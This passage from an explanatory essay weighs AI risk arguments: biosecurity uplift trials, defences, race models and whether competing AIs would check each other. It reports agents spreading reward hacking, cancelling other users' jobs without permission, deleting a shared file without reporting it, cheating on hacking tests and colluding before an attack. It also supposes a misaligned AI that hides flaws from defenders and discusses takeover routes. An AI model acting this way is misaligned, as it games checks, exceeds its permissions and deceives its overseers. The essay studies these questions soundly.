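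Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

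The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI helped beginners much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies suggest that a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle for people who could get good advice.

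That may no longer be true. The models in the laboratory trial often got DNA sequences wrong, and GPT-5 came out only two weeks before it ended. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have become better at using them. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to build or find.

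More recent assessments come mostly from the developers. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

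### Air filters, sewage tests and vaccines

The biological defences that Buterin wants exist, but few buildings or countries have them all. In 2022 researchers reported that far-ultraviolet lamps, whose light barely penetrates skin, cut live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. A year later, the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings, but owners have to follow it only where a local code requires it.

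American health officials now test sewage from cities and aeroplanes for viruses. Most of these tests look for known germs. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a new one, but it costs more.

Progress towards faster vaccine development has been mixed. The first Covid vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which companies can redesign more quickly than other kinds.

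Even if a vaccine is ready in 100 days, other defences are needed to slow the outbreak until then. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every five days. If people didn't change their behaviour, it would reach about 100 million cases by day 100. If clean air and masks slowed the doubling time to 20 days, it would reach only 3,200. Filters also remove almost any airborne germ, so defenders don't have to guess which one an attacker will choose.

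AI can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade others to take it. People also have to install ventilation systems. For now, the difficulty of laboratory work probably protects people from engineered plagues more than any of these defences do, and AI is more likely to reduce that difficulty quickly than to get air filters installed in every school.

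### Defending against a superintelligence

A misaligned superintelligence would be a much harder opponent than a person using AI, because it might find kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to look for. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and defenders can find only ten of them and fix all ten. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a superintelligence that found all 100 could still use the other 90.

Defenders will also use AI to search their own systems for flaws. If that AI is misaligned, it could report most of them and withhold a few. PHP's developers have a person check everything, but they already struggle to keep up.

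Kurzweil admitted in 2004 that each protection "will only work to a certain level of sophistication". Buterin is worried about sudden leaps, which might make adequate defences useless within days. In the worst case he described to 80,000 Hours, whoever first made some great discovery could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and "then they take over everything".

A superintelligence could also choose how to attack. Buterin's examples are hacking, a plague and persuasion. The next table gives the chance that an AI would succeed if it tried all three and the defences worked independently of each other.

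| Each defence stops | If the AI needs all three to work | If any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of attempts | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% of attempts | 0.1% | 27% |
| 99% of attempts | 0.0001% | 3% |

If one route is enough to cause a catastrophe, a single weak defence can undo the benefit of two excellent ones. The defence against persuasion is probably the weakest. Community Notes can correct a misleading post, but it wouldn't stop people from trusting an AI that had been useful to them for years, or from handing it more power because it did its job well.

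Buterin's supporters can reasonably answer that intelligence doesn't overcome every obstacle. A superintelligence would beat anyone at chess, but it couldn't win starting with only a king. Likewise, it can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist or get a germ through a filter that traps it. Defences like these don't depend on outwitting the attacker, though no system would be perfectly safe, because a mathematical proof of security covers only what people thought to specify.

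They can add that a dangerous AI may not be a superintelligence when it first misbehaves. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were far from superintelligent. Secure computers would make it harder for agents like these to hijack other machines, and a failed attempt would warn people while they could still use an emergency pause. Each improvement in defence raises the ability an AI would need to take over.

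This is a strong argument for building the defences but a weak one for building AI faster. AI can already find a flaw in days, while people need months or years to rewrite old software, replace an encryption method or clean the air in every building. Slower AI development would give them more time to do this.

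## Does competition lower or raise the risk?

Companies trying to beat one another have little reason to give defenders the time they need. Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon nevertheless consider competition the best protection against dangerous AI. A simple mathematical model helps test whether a country is safer if it races its rivals, and several experiments from late 2026 bear on whether many AIs would hold one another in check.

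### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much caution teams would give up in order to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four steps:

1. Each team has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and 1.
2. Each team chooses a level of caution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
3. A team's speed is its skill minus its caution, and the fastest team builds the first AI.
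4. The AI turns out well with a probability equal to the winner's caution. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

The losers' caution makes no difference. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have skills of 0.8 and 0.6, and both know it. If hostility is 1, the weaker team loses nothing by abandoning all caution, which gives it a speed of 0.6. The stronger team can stay ahead only by limiting its caution to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

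If hostility is 0.5, the stronger team can raise its caution to 0.4. The weaker team could still overtake it by cutting its own caution below 0.2, but it would then have less than a 20% chance of success. Letting its rival win gives it a 40% chance of something half as good, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 60%. In general,

winner's caution = lead in skill / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. The table averages the result over all the skill levels the teams might have.

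| Number of teams | Average lead | Disaster if *e* = 1 | Disaster if *e* = 0.5 | Disaster if *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% | 58% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. Knowing how skilled the teams are also raises the risk. If two fully hostile teams knew nothing about either team's skill, the risk would be 50% instead of 67%. This weakens the case for companies publishing their research, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

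The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that caution always slows a team down, but customers might prefer a careful company's products. In one case in the model, extra teams can lower the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters far more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough to be careful and still win.

In this model, the huge gap in capabilities that Verdon fears most is the safest case, because a team that is far ahead can take its time. But the model leaves out what the winner does to everyone else afterwards, so people who fear a tyrant more than an accident should still want the leader to have a narrow lead.

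### When racing makes sense

The same scale can show when a country should race. Suppose two countries are equally matched. If both race, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of turning out well, and if both slow down, it has a 95% chance. A country that races alone is sure to win, but its AI still has a 70% chance. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country.

| Hostility | Both race | Both slow down | It races alone | It slows down alone |
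|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0 |

Both countries always do better if both slow down. But a country that expects its rival to race should race too, even if hostility is low. Against a rival that would slow down, a country gains from racing only if hostility is above about 0.53 and it can cheat without getting caught. So the case for racing depends on how bad losing would be, whether inspections work, and above all whether the rival will race regardless.

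### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Many people in American AI assume that America can't slow down because China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) writes that he kept hearing this, often from people who had just admitted that they weren't experts on China. He interviewed a dozen experts on China.

Good evidence supports Kyle Chan's view that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through the economy. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want to be able to monitor and steer its use. MERICS's *China's next five year bet* contrasts China's approach with the billions the United States is spending on superintelligence. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote, when the government published a plan for spreading AI in August 2025, that the next stage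 "isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!" Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus partly to constraints on the industry, so it might change if Chinese companies had more chips.

Other analysts think Americans have misread China's interest in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the state builds computing centres and funds research, and expects companies to turn the breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence "the ultimate goal". In March 2026 China's new five-year plan became the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). After two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, were released, The Wire China called it a misconception that the country's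 laboratories weren't focused on frontier AI.

Both sides can be right, because companies may want something their government does not yet consider a priority. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the researcher jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. The article did not call for slowing down and may not reflect a change of policy, but a government that believed the warning would have a reason to make a deal.

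None of this rules out a secret programme, but it gives little support to the claim that China will race for superintelligence whatever America does. The closest race is between a few American companies that are only months apart. The model implies that this is dangerous, but the companies are all under one government, which could make them slow down together.

### Would rival AIs stay evenly matched?

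Many AIs can hold one another in check only if none gets far ahead. In 2024, Vitalik Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours why he doubts that this would last. If every AI improves at the same steady rate, a leader that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But if better AIs also improve faster, because they do more of the research, the lead keeps growing.

The next table shows the simplest version, in which an AI with twice the ability grows at twice the rate. The follower starts with an ability of 1 and a growth rate of 100% a year.

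| Years | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

The contestants look evenly matched for most of the year, but within weeks they no longer do. Buterin asked whether they would really "roughly stay within sight of each other" in such an unpredictable environment.

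Growth like this can't continue indefinitely, because chips and power stations take time to build. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects such limits to keep several AIs in contention, and adds that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. So far the leading companies have stayed close, and published models have helped others catch up. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, so a three-month lead now represents about twice as much progress as it used to. If the rate of improvement keeps rising, Buterin will probably be right.

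### Would they fail independently?

A balance also requires that the AIs aren't all misaligned together. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If their failures are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one is misaligned but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all of them are. If they share a flaw, the chance that all five are misaligned could be as high as 10%. Having many AIs therefore makes it more likely that at least one will be misaligned, and helps only if the others are aligned.

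They may not be, because developers use similar training methods and data, and bad behaviour can spread from one AI to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automatic check without doing the task. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and none had yet submitted anything, 33% cheated. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% went on to cheat.

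Cheating carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated on a different task, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents were teammates that could read one another's work, and rival agents might share less. But as agents from different companies increasingly work on the same software, they will see how the others cheat.

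Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Even AIs with good aims may fail to check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

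Teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 on Opus 4.7, and 5 on the older Opus 4.1. The gap wasn't always larger for more capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

On the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer dangers and fixed fewer of those they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent did its own part and left the safety of the whole program to the others, much as bystanders do in an emergency.

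For anyone who hopes AIs will police one another, the results of the attempted remedies should be more worrying than the gap itself. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

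However, these agents were colleagues, and none stood to gain by exposing another's mistake. The study therefore did not test David Brin's proposal to reward AIs for reporting their rivals. It is evidence against the idea that having many AIs is enough to bring safety, but weaker evidence about competition.

### When everyone has their own agent

A second set of experiments comes closer to the personal AIs that Verdon wants people to own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in which people had to share something scarce, and compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

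| What people shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software fixes | Share of the best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where people placed group orders or made bookings, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often.

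Some of the failures were passive. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Other failures were more like conflict. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. But in more than half of the group-order runs, Claude agents made unfounded claims about people.

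The remedies are more encouraging for people who dislike central control. In the clinic, giving every agent a few standing instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents who knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. These results make Robin Hanson's hope that AIs could live under a shared law look more plausible. But the researchers wrote the rules, and the agents had no strong reason to break them, whereas misaligned AIs might have one.

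### Would they protect people?

A balance among AIs could fail to protect people, as the balance among European powers failed to protect Africa. Suppose two equally strong AIs each control 40% of the world's resources, and people own the remaining 20%. If the AIs fight over people's share, each could lose what it has. If they divide it peacefully, people are left with nothing and the AIs stay balanced, with 50% each.

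So competition protects people only if at least one AI strong enough to interfere loses something when another AI robs them, or cares about them for its own reasons. None of these experiments tested whether one AI would defend people against another if it would lose something by doing so.

### What the market has produced so far

Competition might still reduce the risk if customers chose well-behaved models and developers responded. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

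| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely with each other. That is a point in favour of competition, since neither company needed a law to achieve this. But all the developers face the same market, and the worst model cheats almost 80 times as often as the best. Google alone sells models with cheating rates of 8% and 63%. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot that anyone can download were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This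 is a problem for Verdon in particular, because those are the models people can run on their own computers.

This is probably because customers often can't tell a cheat from a success, so they pay the same for both. Even at the best rate, 0.8%, an agent that does a million tasks a day cheats 8,000 times a day. And a low rate on small tasks doesn't show how a model would behave if it had a chance to seize power.

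### What a single developer would hide

The results also show that competition lets researchers compare models from different developers. Paliskara and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, found faults in the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba by running them in the same scenarios. If one organisation had built all the world's AI, nobody outside it could have compared the 0.8% and 62.8% figures.

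Outside testers have also caught models from the best laboratories cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% across 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the rates aren't comparable. The institute reports that when it asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's account of itself, or on its owner's account of it.

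A single controlling power could also do great harm deliberately. Buterin, who was born in Russia, told 80,000 Hours that the authorities there let a protest happen, identify the protesters with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. He suggested that people who would trust their own government with control of the world's AI should imagine picking a major government at random. In a later essay he proposed "adversarial interoperability", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. The term usually means making products that work with a dominant company's services without its permission, so that customers can leave.

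He also gave the best argument for central control, that people could press an emergency switch if they needed to and nobody would be racing. But ending a dangerous race doesn't require a single developer. Suppose a law made every team in the race model keep its caution at 0.9 or higher. The most skilled team would still win, no team would have to merge with another, and with two fully hostile teams the risk of disaster would fall from 67% to below 10%. The law would have to bind everyone in the race, which is easier among American companies than between countries.

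### What would settle it

If competition makes companies careless, they probably test new models for less time when a rival is close behind than when they are well ahead. Nobody can check this yet, because companies seldom publish how long they test. A law that made them disclose it would produce the evidence within a few years and barely slow development.

Gray Swan has created a natural test of the market, because customers can now see which models cheat. If the worst developers have caught up by the end of 2027 without any legal pressure, that will be good evidence that competition improves behaviour once buyers are informed. If Grok and the downloadable models still cheat in a large share of runs and sell well, the market needs rules.

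Testing whether AIs would keep each other in check requires a harder experiment. Researchers could take strong models from different developers, give each a different owner, and secretly instruct one to steal from the people in the scenario, allowing it to offer the others a share for keeping quiet. If the others reliably reported and stopped the theft, and continued to do so as models became more capable, Andreessen and Verdon would have real evidence for their view. If the others took the bribe, adding more AIs would only increase the number stealing from people.
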